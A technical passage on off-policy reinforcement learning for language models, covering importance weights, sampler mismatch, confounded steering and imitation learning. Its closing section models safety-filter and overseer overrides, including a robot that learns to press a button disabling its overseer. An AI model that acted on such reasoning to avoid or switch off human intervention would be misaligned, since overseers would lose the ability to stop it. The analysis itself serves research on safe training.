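where π_old comes from the trainer and C is a fixed cap. Without the cap, this factor would turn the recomputed denominator back into the sampler's. The cap prevents single tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the update. According to their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the method improved ordinary training in 16-bit precision. It also preserved the final performance when the inference engine used 8-bit numbers to save time, a much coarser approximation of the trainer's model.

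Applying the method first required modifying vLLM, because the engine did not return the probabilities it had sampled from. A language model outputs a score for each possible token. Before choosing a token, the engine can divide the scores by a temperature, penalize repetition and remove unlikely tokens. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the older version reported log-probabilities after penalties and temperature, while the newer one computes them from the original scores. Probabilities computed from the original scores can be useful for seeing what the model itself predicts, but they are the wrong denominator for an importance weight.

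Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the engine samples at a temperature of 0.5. This squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the second token appears 5.9 percent of the time. To recover the model's distribution at temperature 1, the second token needs a weight of 0.2/0.059, or 3.4. If the denominator is the model's original probability of 0.2 instead, the weight is 1 and corrects nothing.

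vLLM has since added an option that returns the processed values. *vLLM V0 to V1*, an account of moving a training system called PipelineRL to the newer engine, reports that this setting removed the obvious offset in the average log-probability. The training curves still differed from the reference until the developers had fixed other things. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) states the requirement for any such record: the stored probabilities must include every sampling transformation and the rescaling that follows.

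### When the sampler never produces some tokens

Many systems generate text with *top-p sampling*, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p and discards the rest. If four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and p is 0.9, the sampler keeps the first three and discards the fourth. After rescaling, the sampler's probabilities are 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 and 0, so each remaining token has an importance weight of 0.95. The average weight is therefore 0.95 instead of 1, and the missing 0.05 is the original probability of the discarded token, which the sampler cannot produce.

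The loss compounds over a long text. If top-p removes exactly 1 percent of the probability at every token, the 1,000-token texts that the sampler can still produce hold only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent, of the model's probability over texts of that length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, switched top-p off in their experiments for this reason.

The other remedy is to replay the sampling mask in training. The code stores the set S of tokens that survived at each position, and computes both the current and the old probability within that set:

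ratio = [π_θ(a) / Σ_S π_θ(k)] / [π_old(a) / Σ_S π_old(k)]

DeepSeek used this method for its V3.2 model, released in 2025. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses a related idea. Its algorithm restricts the policy to the top-p tokens of a periodically updated copy of the policy.

Replaying the mask changes the policy being trained to the model together with top-p sampling, and for that policy a ratio of 1 at the first step is correct. A discarded token gets no gradient at that position, as with invalid-action masks. Replaying the mask suits a model that users will also run with top-p sampling. Without the mask, the model's behaviour depends partly on tokens that training never tested.

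### How a wrong denominator biases the update

Let m(y) be the recorded probability. An update that weights by π/m has the expected value

E_μ[(π/m) f] = Σ π(y) · (μ(y)/m(y)) · f(y)

and its bias is Σ π(y) (μ(y)/m(y) − 1) f(y). If m equals μ, the bias is zero. If m equals π, as with a recomputed denominator, the expression reduces to Σ μ(y) f(y), the uncorrected update.

A partly correct denominator can help. Suppose the code records (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the three patches, which is closer to the true (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) than π is. With a baseline of 0.8, the score of the special case rises by 0.02, whereas the uncorrected update lowers it by 0.06 and the on-policy update raises it by 0.075. However, the weights no longer average to 1, so the baseline again affects the direction of the update.

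The bias depends on the quotient μ/m, so errors on rare samples do the most harm. Recording 0.65 instead of 0.7 for the century rule changes its weight by 8 percent, while the same absolute error for the broken function, 0.05 instead of 0.1, doubles its weight from 6 to 12.

If nobody recorded μ, a developer can estimate it from the samples, and the estimate sometimes works better than the true value. Suppose 100 hinted attempts contain 65, 22 and 13 patches of the three kinds. With the true μ, the weighted average reward is 0.258, because this batch happens to contain too few century rules and too many special cases. Dividing by the observed shares (0.65, 0.22, 0.13) instead gives each kind of patch exactly its share under π, and the average is 0.25. Hanna, Niekum and Stone found in 2019 that estimating μ from the same data often lowers the error in evaluating one policy from another policy's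 samples.

Counting can estimate the sampler's probabilities only when the same action appears many times. Long texts almost never repeat, so the developer would need a second model to predict those probabilities, and its predictions would have to be accurate even for rare outputs. In a 2018 study on medical records, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues found that neural networks could give badly calibrated estimates of how doctors chose treatments, while a simple method that averaged over similar patients did better. Any such estimate also assumes that the data include the information the steering process used to make its choices.

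*Doubly robust* estimators add a second safeguard, a model q(y) that predicts the reward. The estimate of the expected reward is the average prediction under π plus a weighted correction for the prediction errors:

Σ π(y) q(y) + E_μ[(π/m)(R − q)]

Its bias is Σ π (μ/m − 1)(R − q). This is zero if either the recorded probabilities or the reward predictions are exact, and small if both are nearly right. For the three patches, suppose the code misses the steering completely and the predicted rewards are (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). The estimate is then 0.11 too high, compared with 0.55 for the plain average of the hinted rewards. For language models, computing the estimate's first term requires fresh attempts without the note, but the reward model can score them without running any tests.

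### The price of exact weights

Exact weights make a few samples count for a lot. The *effective sample size* expresses this as the share of equally weighted samples that would carry about as much information:

ESS = (E[w])² / E[w²]

For the three patches, E[w] is 1 and E[w²] is 4.06, so the effective sample size is about 25 percent of the actual sample size. The broken function accounts for almost nine tenths of E[w²], although only a tenth of the hinted attempts contain it. A group of eight hinted attempts includes no broken patch 43 percent of the time, and in those groups no weighting can make up for the missing failures.

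Effective sample size is only a rule of thumb for noise, because the noise also depends on the values that the weights multiply. If the baseline is the model's true average of 0.25, the weighted gradient from a hinted attempt is about as noisy as the ordinary gradient from an unhinted one. If the baseline is the hinted average of 0.8, the variance is ten times as large, because every broken patch then has an advantage of −0.8, multiplied by a weight of 6. GRPO would use the hinted average, since its baseline is the average reward of the group, so a developer who weights hinted samples should also weight the rewards in the baseline.

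Length makes the problem much worse. A ratio of 1.01 at each token multiplies to about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and a ratio of 0.99 to about 0.00004. The average weight remains 1, but for long texts most weights are near zero and a few are enormous. Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance of the full sequence ratio can grow like (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² is the variance of a single token's ratio and T is the number of tokens. If the tokens' ratios vary independently with χ² = 0.01, the effective sample size for 1,000-token texts is about 1/21,000 of the actual number of samples, or 0.005 percent.

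Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product but adds some bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token given the text before it, but the earlier text still comes from the sampler. The later text does too. Suppose that after picking the century rule, the coding model would implement it correctly half the time without the note and every time with it. The token-level weight corrects how often the choice appears, but the choice still receives a reward of 1 instead of 0.5. According to Li, this kind of bias can grow with the square of the text's length.

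### Capped, masked and sequence-level weights

In practice, developers give up some accuracy to reduce noise. Truncation lowers any weight above a cap to the cap. Masking sets the weight to zero for any sample whose ratio falls outside an interval. With a cap of 2, a mask that keeps ratios from 0.5 to 2, and a baseline of 0.8, the three patches get the following expected updates.

| Weighting | Century rule | Special case | Broken function |
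|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.14 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Exact | +0.075 | +0.075 | −0.15 |
| Capped at 2 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Masked outside 0.5–2 | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 |

The cap removes only about 30 percent of the error on the special case and still gets its sign wrong. The mask is worse than no correction because it discards the century rule and the broken function, the two patches whose frequency the note changed most. The lowered score of the special case then makes the broken function more likely. A mask makes sense when extreme ratios come from numerical accidents, but after strong steering, the samples with extreme ratios are the ones that need the most correction.

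Yu and colleagues compared these methods for accidental mismatch. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over three runs.

| Treatment of the ratio | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact, per token | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
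| Capped, per token | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Masked, per token | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Capped, whole sequence | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Masked, whole sequence | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| Cap tied to confidence | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The last row is their own method, which caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. This allows a ratio of about 3.1 at p = 0.1 but only 1.2 at p = 0.9. The cap is looser for unlikely tokens because the same disagreement between engines changes their ratios much more, so a fixed cap acts mostly on them. The gains over ordinary masking are small, and repeated runs of the same method sometimes differed by more than the methods did.

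The evidence is clearer for weights below 1. When Yu and colleagues raised the smallest weights to at least about one half, the first model's average accuracy fell from 34.8 to 6.0 percent, far below the 28.9 percent it had before training. Small weights belong to tokens that the inference engine produces much more often than the trainer would. *CoScale-RL* (2026) traces instability mainly to penalizing such tokens when they appear in wrong answers. These tokens resemble the failures that continue to affect training under a fixed sampler, and a small weight nearly removes their effect on the model's updates.

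In whole-sequence methods, the product of the token ratios depends on the answer's length. In Li's example, a ratio of 1.1 per token multiplies to 2.6 over 10 tokens and almost 14,000 over 100. A mask on the product would keep the short answer and reject the long one, so the model would learn mostly from short answers. The geometric mean of the token ratios is 1.1 in both cases, but it is also exactly 1 for ratios of 10 and 0.1. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages the absolute values of the log-ratios, so that opposite shifts cannot cancel. In a test on 1,024 answers, the geometric mean accepted 195 that *CARM*'s rule rejected, and rejected one that *CARM*'s rule accepted.

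Their training results show that the rankings of methods carry over poorly from one setting to another. On mathematics with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was 64.1 percent without a mask, 57.9 with token masking, 67.3 with the geometric mean and 70.4 with their rule. The token mask, one of the best methods in Yu and colleagues' comparison, thus lowered accuracy on mathematics, but it raised the same model's accuracy on programming tasks from 58.4 to 65.4 percent.

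Correcting at both the token and answer levels may work better than choosing one. In the VeXact experiments, the corrected run that came closest to the zero-mismatch reference capped token weights and also rejected whole answers with a large accumulated mismatch. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a large training run that similarly masked individual tokens and dropped any attempt containing a token with a ratio below 0.00001. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that masks and caps can themselves lead to collapse in long runs, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead.

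Another option is to remove the mismatch at its source. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that using identical numerical routines in both engines produced identical probabilities, faster learning and higher rewards. In *Sampler Replay* (2026), the trainer reproduces the sampler's computation. Combined with a more precise output layer, this made the ratios almost always 1, and importance weighting no longer helped. Neither approach suits a hint, because the developer adds the hint to make the sampler different.

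*Sparse-RL* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test for steering because it changes the sampler deliberately. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text. *Sparse-RL* compresses these results during sampling, which saves 35 to 53 percent of the memory but makes the model continue from an incomplete version of its own text, while the trainer uses the full text. To correct for this, the method weights each token by its probability with the full memory divided by its probability with the compressed memory. It drops an attempt if any token's ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.0001.

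With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a compression method called SnapKV, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 40.4 percent before training, 34.0 after uncorrected training, and 48.5 after corrected training. Training without compression reached 53.1. With another compression method, R-KV, the score was 45.1 without the correction and 51.4 with it. The correction recovered most of the loss in both cases, but the conditions were favorable. The code had the exact probability of every sampled token, and the compressed model mostly wrote text that the full model might also have written.

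### Checking whether the weights include the steering

Training libraries can report the mismatch at every step. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) lists the measures that the library verl records, including the KL divergence, which is the average of log π_rollout − log π_old over the sampled tokens, and the variance of the token ratios. For the three patches, the corresponding values are 1.10 and 3.06. The documentation of Swift, another library, also lists the effective sample size and an option to record all these measures without correcting anything. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a method that uses the effective sample size to adjust the strength of the weighting for each batch.

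These measures can reveal a growing problem. Yang and colleagues compared two training runs, one that sent new parameters to the inference engine after every step and one that sent them after every eight. With updates every eight steps, the KL divergence developed sharp spikes and the evaluation score fell from a peak of about 0.34 to 0.14, while the score in the other run stayed near 0.30.

All of these measures fail if the denominator is wrong, as does the estimate of total variation distance. In the VeXact experiments with a recomputed π_old, the KL divergence estimate came from the same PPO ratio that the update used. It stayed close to that of the zero-mismatch run for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Software can also substitute the wrong denominator and keep running. For its sequence mask, Swift uses the inference engine's log-probabilities if they are available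 and otherwise uses the stored ones for π_old. In the second case, the mask still checks how far the policy has moved, but it no longer includes the engine mismatch.

The average weight should be close to 1. If it clearly differs from 1, either the recorded probabilities are wrong or the sampler cannot produce some outputs that the policy can. This check is only partial, because the average is also 1 if the code divides π by itself.

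Comparing against samples drawn without the steering avoids this weakness. Before the first gradient step, the developer draws one batch with the note and another without it, then compares the weighted average reward of the first with the plain average of the second. For the three patches, both should be about 0.25. If the weighted average is still 0.8, the weights have not corrected for the note's effect. The same comparison works for traits the tests don't measure, such as the length of the patch.

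Noise in the weights limits this test. The weighted share of broken patches in 100 hinted attempts has a standard error of 0.18 around its true value of 0.6, compared with 0.05 for the share in 100 unhinted attempts. For long texts, where a few attempts have nearly all the weight, the comparison is useless even before training begins. The developer can still regularly run the partly trained model without the note and measure what it does.

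## When the steering process knew something the model did not

Importance weights change how much each sample counts but not its reward. Using them therefore assumes that a recorded action would have earned the same average reward if the policy had chosen it without steering. This assumption can fail when the steering process knew something that the model did not.

Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of two actions is rewarded. On heads, action A has reward 1 and action B has reward 0, and on tails the rewards are swapped. The steering process observes the flip and always picks the rewarded action. The policy does not observe it and picks each action half the time. Because the coin is fair, the steering process also picks each action half the time overall, so its probabilities match the policy's and every importance ratio is 1. The average reward in the log is 1 with or without importance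 weights, but the policy alone averages 0.5. The recorded probabilities are correct, so the error does not come from the denominator, unlike the error with a recomputed π_old.

With only these two actions, the policy can't do better than guessing, so the inflated reward doesn't mislead it. Suppose there is also a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.8. The steering process takes the safe action a third of the time, regardless of the coin, and otherwise picks the winning action. If the policy gives each action a probability of one third, all the ratios are again 1.

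| | A | B | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward in the log | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average reward without steering | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Update from the log | +0.022 | +0.022 | −0.044 |
| On-policy update | −0.033 | −0.033 | +0.067 |

The update from the log has the wrong sign for every action. It teaches the model to guess, because guessing worked for the steering process, which had access to the coin's result.

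The coin is a *confounder*, hidden information that influenced both the steering and the reward. In the notation of causal inference, E[R | A] = 1 is the average reward in the cases where someone picked A, and E[R | do(A)] = 0.5 is the average reward if A is carried out regardless of the coin. Training needs the second quantity, but the log contains only the first. More data would not help, because the log would be exactly the same if both actions always gave a reward of 1. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states that, in general, logged data of this kind do not determine the effect of an action without further assumptions or extra information.

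A steering process can know more than the model without creating a confounder. The developer's note about century years changes which patches the model writes, but the tests give a finished patch the same score either way. An overseer who knows which of two servers is down and redirects the model's commands to the working one does create a confounder, because the same command would often have failed without the overseer.

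### Bounds for a single decision

Confounding can also make actions look worse than they are. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), describe an imaginary casino with two slot machines. A gambler's preferred machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The machines sense both and pay less to gamblers who follow their preference. Gamblers who choose freely win 15 percent of the time on either machine. When state inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, the gamblers win 30 percent of the time on either machine, which is the legal minimum.

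Standard learning algorithms do no better than chance in this casino, since both machines pay the same on average. But a gambler's inclination contains information about the hidden factors. Someone drawn to the first machine would win 15 percent of the time there and 45 percent on the second, and the odds are reversed for someone drawn to the second. Bareinboim and colleagues propose a rule that compares following the inclination with going against it. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard algorithm fell about 150 wins short of the best possible strategy, while one that used their rule and the free-choice data fell about one win short.

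The rule requires the learner to see the informed choice before acting. In the coin example, a policy that could see what the steering process was about to pick would copy it and earn 1. Once the steering is gone, there is no informed choice to see, so the rule cannot be applied.

Another approach is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden fact influenced the choices, and to calculate the range of rewards compatible with that limit. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, do this for single decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug. They compare an action's odds given the recorded information with its true odds, which also depend on what was hidden, and assume that the two differ by at most a factor of Γ. If the action's recorded probability is e, its usual weight is 1/e, and its true weight lies between

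1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

With Γ = 1 there is no confounding, and both ends equal 1/e.

Suppose there are again only two actions, and the steering process picks the paying one 90 percent of the time. The average reward in the log is 0.9, and the policy alone still earns 0.5. The recorded odds of A are 1 to 1, while the true odds are 9 to 1 on heads and 1 to 9 on tails. Γ is therefore 9, and the weights lie between 1.11 and 10. In the worst case, all of A's successes have the smallest weight and all its failures the largest:

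(0.9 × 1.11) / (0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.5

The best case gives 0.99, so the range is 0.5 to 0.99, and the true value lies at its lower end. If a developer assumed a Γ of only 3, the range would be 0.75 to 0.96 and would not include the true value.

Kallus and Zhou use such ranges to choose a policy. They fix a baseline, such as the current standard of care, and pick the policy with the best worst-case improvement over it. If the assumed Γ is large enough and the baseline is itself one of the candidates, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This guarantee also requires that the people or programs that produced the data had some chance of taking each action in every hidden circumstance.

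The test case is hormone replacement therapy. An observational study linked the therapy to 40 to 50 percent less coronary heart disease, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of a parallel randomized trial early because heart disease had become dangerously common. In tests that combined data from the two studies with simulated effects, learning from the confounded data could produce harmful policies, while the robust method could improve on the baseline.

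In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) derive a formula for the narrowest range that the data and Γ allow. In the coin example, the true weights of an action that occurs half the time must average 2, which lowers the top of the range from 0.99 to 0.94. The formula also replaces Kallus and Zhou's numerical search for the worst weights, which can be unstable.

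No finite Γ describes a steering process that always picks the paying action. Reweighting can't help either, because the log contains no failures that could receive more weight. A cruder bound still works if the lowest possible reward is known. For a single decision, the method of Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assigns an action the value

P(a) × average logged reward + (1 − P(a)) × lowest possible reward

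The original coin gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is what the policy earns alone. For longer tasks, the method also assumes the worst next state whenever the logged action differs from the action it is evaluating.

Li and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on video games. In their version of Pong, an expert program sees the whole screen, but the learner's recordings leave out the opponent and the score. The expert tends to play to the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so center shots look better in the recordings than they are. Standard learners trained on these recordings never found an effective policy. Across twelve Atari games with hidden information, the pessimistic method consistently beat the standard algorithm it was built on.

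The bound guarantees a minimum reward, but the action with the highest bound isn't always the best one. In the example with the safe action, the bound is 0.33 for A and B and 0.27 for the safe action. A learner that maximizes the bound would guess between A and B and get a reward of 0.5, although the safe action gives 0.8.

### Hidden information at every step

A hidden fact does much more damage when it influences a whole series of decisions than when it influences only one. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a task in which the actions don't affect the reward. A hidden fact U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final reward equals U. At each of T steps, the behaviour policy picks action 0 or 1. Its odds of picking action 1 are √Γ to 1 if U is 1, and 1 to √Γ if U is 0.

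Every policy earns 0.5 in this task. But a run that contains only action 1 is Γ^(T/2) times as common when U is 1 as when U is 0. Someone who uses importance weights to evaluate the policy "always pick action 1" will therefore arrive, even with unlimited data, at

Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2))

With Γ = 2, this is 0.59 for one step, 0.85 for five and 0.97 for ten. If U influenced only one of the ten steps, it would stay at 0.59. An overseer who uses inside knowledge to step in once therefore has a limited effect, but guiding every command in a long terminal session this way can make the log almost useless for this purpose.

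The Γ in this formula differs from Kallus and Zhou's. It compares the odds under one value of the hidden fact with the odds under another, so a steering process that finds the rewarded action 90 percent of the time has a Γ of 81 rather than the 9 it would have under their definition. Using a plausible value from one paper in the other's formula will give the wrong range.

Namkoong and colleagues derive useful bounds for confounding at a single step. They assume that the analyst knows which step is confounded, that all other decisions depended only on recorded information, and that the data cover the actions under evaluation. A simple lower bound divides positive rewards by Γ and multiplies negative ones by Γ. Their tighter bound also uses the requirement that the hidden likelihood ratios average 1.

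The researchers tested both sets of bounds on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated doctors first chose whether to give antibiotics, and that choice depended on unrecorded illnesses, with a Γ of 5. With the tighter bounds, the ranges for giving and withholding antibiotics stayed apart up to an assumed Γ of 5.6, so the analysis could identify the better policy. With the simple bounds, the ranges overlapped once the assumed Γ reached 1.75. Even without confounding at the other steps, the researchers found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps.

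### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

The error grows with the number of steps because each informed action is another clue to the hidden fact. A model trained to predict such logs learns to infer the fact from these clues. When it later acts by itself, it may treat its own guesses as clues too.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. Its simplest case has the same structure as the coin example. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows the contents always opens the one with the prize. Someone who sees the steering process pick A can conclude that the coin shows heads, so P(heads | A) = 1. If the policy picks A at random, its choice gives no information about the coin, so P(heads | do(A)) = 0.5. A model that learned only from the log applies the first probability to its own choice and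 confidently predicts a reward.

With repeated choices, the mistake can outweigh real feedback. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, the best of which pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss favors any other given machine over machine 3 as the best by 3 to 1. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice counts as evidence of 6 to 1 in favor of machine 3. Together they make machine 3 twice as likely as any other to be the best. The model therefore tends to pick it again, and each repetition adds more false evidence.

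Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each way of updating. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine. In one of those, the model picked machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times in that run. When the model learned only from the outcomes of its actions, all three runs moved toward the best machine.

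The same distinction applies to language models, where the model's own earlier sentences are actions and the user's are observations. If a model guesses a fact about a restaurant's menu and then treats its guess as a statement by someone who knew, it will repeat the mistake. The effect is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information, but it can be large when the text is ambiguous. Training on a corpus full of the model's own output reinforces the error.

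### Imitating a better-informed expert

A model can sometimes discover the hidden fact while it acts. Suppose the coin stays the same for ten rounds and the model sees each reward. The best strategy is to guess once, then repeat the action after a 1 and switch after a 0, which earns 0.95 per round on average. But the steering process knows the coin and never earns a 0, so its log contains no example of switching. The rule "repeat the last action" fits the log just as well, and a model that follows it earns either ten 1s or ten 0s, for an average of 0.5 per round.

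Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study when a learner can make up for not seeing a context that the expert sees and that stays fixed throughout an episode. They compare two kinds of imitation. *Behavioral cloning* trains a model to predict an expert's recorded actions. In *DAgger*, an on-policy method, the learner acts, and the expert then provides the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached.

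An on-policy learner with access to the history can match the expert's average performance in the long run under two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal the context, and the learner must be able to recover from early mistakes with limited loss of performance. If the context is a coin tossed anew before every action, the first condition fails because past rewards don't help predict the next toss. Cloning lacks this guarantee even when both conditions hold, because early mistakes can continue to mislead the model.

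In a test with five slot machines, the learners saw a noisy signal of whether each choice was right. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal contained any information. The off-policy learner, which treated its own past choices as the expert's, succeeded in some settings and failed in others that differed only slightly. Where it failed, it repeated its first random choice for 2,000 steps and was right a fifth of the time. It succeeded over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to the greater overlap between the expert's histories and the learner's.

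A similar pattern appeared with simulated running robots. In one task, only the expert knew the target speed, and the learner saw whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned policy the last five time steps made it perform worse. DAgger had no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to hidden information that changes within an episode.

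Giving a model more information can make it perform worse, even when the expert knows nothing the model doesn't. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake when it sees a pedestrian, and it drives well.

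The usual test on held-out data doesn't detect this error. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game, where a model that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. But when the two models drove, the one that saw past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

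Researchers disagree about whether the cause is causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier paper attributed the problem to covariate shift instead, meaning that the learner's mistakes lead it into situations missing from the demonstrations. The coin that stays fixed for ten rounds involves both problems, because the expert's actions reveal something that the learner's do not and the log contains no failures. According to the 2026 paper, each known instance has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on another instance.

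### Comparing the remedies

If the training code records the hidden information, importance weights can work again. If the steering process picks the winning action 90 percent of the time, the sampler's probability given the coin is 0.9 for a winning action and 0.1 for a losing one. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1, and the weighted average reward is 0.5, the correct value. If the steering process always picks the winning action, every weight is 0.5 and the weighted average is again 0.5, but this is correct only because the losing actions, which are never sampled, have a reward of 0. If their reward were −1, the policy's true average reward would be 0, but the estimate would still be 0.5.

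Another remedy is to include the coin's result in the policy's own input. The policy then learns to pick the winner, which is useful only if the result will still be available after training. If nobody recorded the hidden fact, observable proxies for it may be enough. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) reconstructs the expected reward from such proxies, under mathematical conditions that require them to carry enough information about the hidden context.

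A learner can learn to recover from its mistakes if the expert is asked what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches. In the ten-round game, the expert would say to switch after a failed guess, a response that never appears in the log. Ortega and colleagues use a related scheme, in which the model's own action enters the history but the training loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's choice. Neither scheme can make up for information the learner never gets, so with a single toss the policy would still earn 0.5.

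Learning from an expert can also take many queries. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, DAgger needed hundreds for a simple car-control task and tens of thousands for a hopping robot. Their own method trains one network that can use any subset of its inputs, then finds the right subset by running the candidates or by asking the expert about cases where the candidates disagree. Running the candidates took only tens of episodes on these two tasks. Asking the expert took far fewer queries than DAgger, but didn't work on Atari games.

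Ortega and colleagues describe the problem as open when only old recordings are available. Once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording.

Bounds can be computed without the hidden fact or an expert, but they require a value for Γ, which the data can't provide. Kallus and Zhou suggest judging it against known factors, for example by asking whether an unrecorded variable could have influenced treatment as much as age did. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the analyst can trust the estimate if the range is narrow and should collect more data if it is wide. This holds only if Γ is large enough. In the coin example, Γ = 3 gave a narrower range than Γ = 9, but the narrower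 range was wrong.

A developer who controls the steering, unlike someone analyzing old medical records, can also compare steered attempts with unsteered ones, as when checking importance weights. In the coin example, 100 unsteered attempts would average about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. The gap between that and the steered average of 1 is large enough to show that the steered result depended on seeing the coin.

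## Actions replaced by masks, safety filters and overseers

A safety filter that replaces a delete command with a directory listing changes one action, as does a supervisor who stops a robot at a doorway. A policy trained under such overrides may learn to act as if nobody could intervene, or it may learn to avoid the interventions. The outcome depends largely on which action the training code stores and how the algorithm estimates future rewards.

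### A decision process with overrides

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, rewards, rules for how each action changes the state, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the virtual policy is π. For a given π, these probabilities make up the empirical policy μ. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activations before letting it proceed.

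A small example shows how algorithms differ in this setting. A robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far end of a corridor. In the corridor, an overseer turns "forward" into "stop" half the time, and a stop ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Before entering, the robot can press a button that disables the overseer, but pressing it subtracts 0.1 from the reward. With γ = 1, entering directly earns 0.5 on average, and pressing the button first earns 0.9.

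*Q-learning* keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward from carrying out action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the value of the executed action toward

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions there. When the overseer stops the robot, the update changes the value of stopping. The value of going forward stays at 1, because going forward earns 1 whenever it actually happens. The maximum in the corridor is therefore 1, so entering directly has a value of 1 and pressing the button a value of 0.9. The robot leaves the button alone.

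*Sarsa* replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, which can be either the proposed action or the one that replaced it when there are overrides. Virtual Sarsa uses an action sampled from the policy, which gives the same values as Q-learning once the policy always proposes going forward. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment received. Half the time this is a stop, so entering directly has a value of only 0.5, and the robot presses the button.

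Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not the current one, because it picks the action with the highest value as if that action were certain to go through. Suppose the corridor also allows walking slowly, which earns 0.8 and is never stopped by the overseer. Proposing to go forward earns only 0.5 on average, but the value of going forward in the table is still 1, so the robot proposes it.

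Direct reward maximization, by contrast, accounts for overrides. *Evolution strategies*, for example, try altered versions of the policy and move toward those with the highest total reward. That total includes the effect of every override, so a robot trained this way would learn to walk slowly if it had no button.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the process without overrides, provided that every action continues to be carried out in every state. A filter that always blocks deletions violates this condition. The value of deleting then stays wherever it started, and the policy may keep proposing it. Ordinary random exploration doesn't help, since the filter blocks random deletions too. With empirical Sarsa, the equations may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case where the override applies only if the policy picks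 one action with probability 1, and no policy is best according to its own values.

### Off switches and whisky

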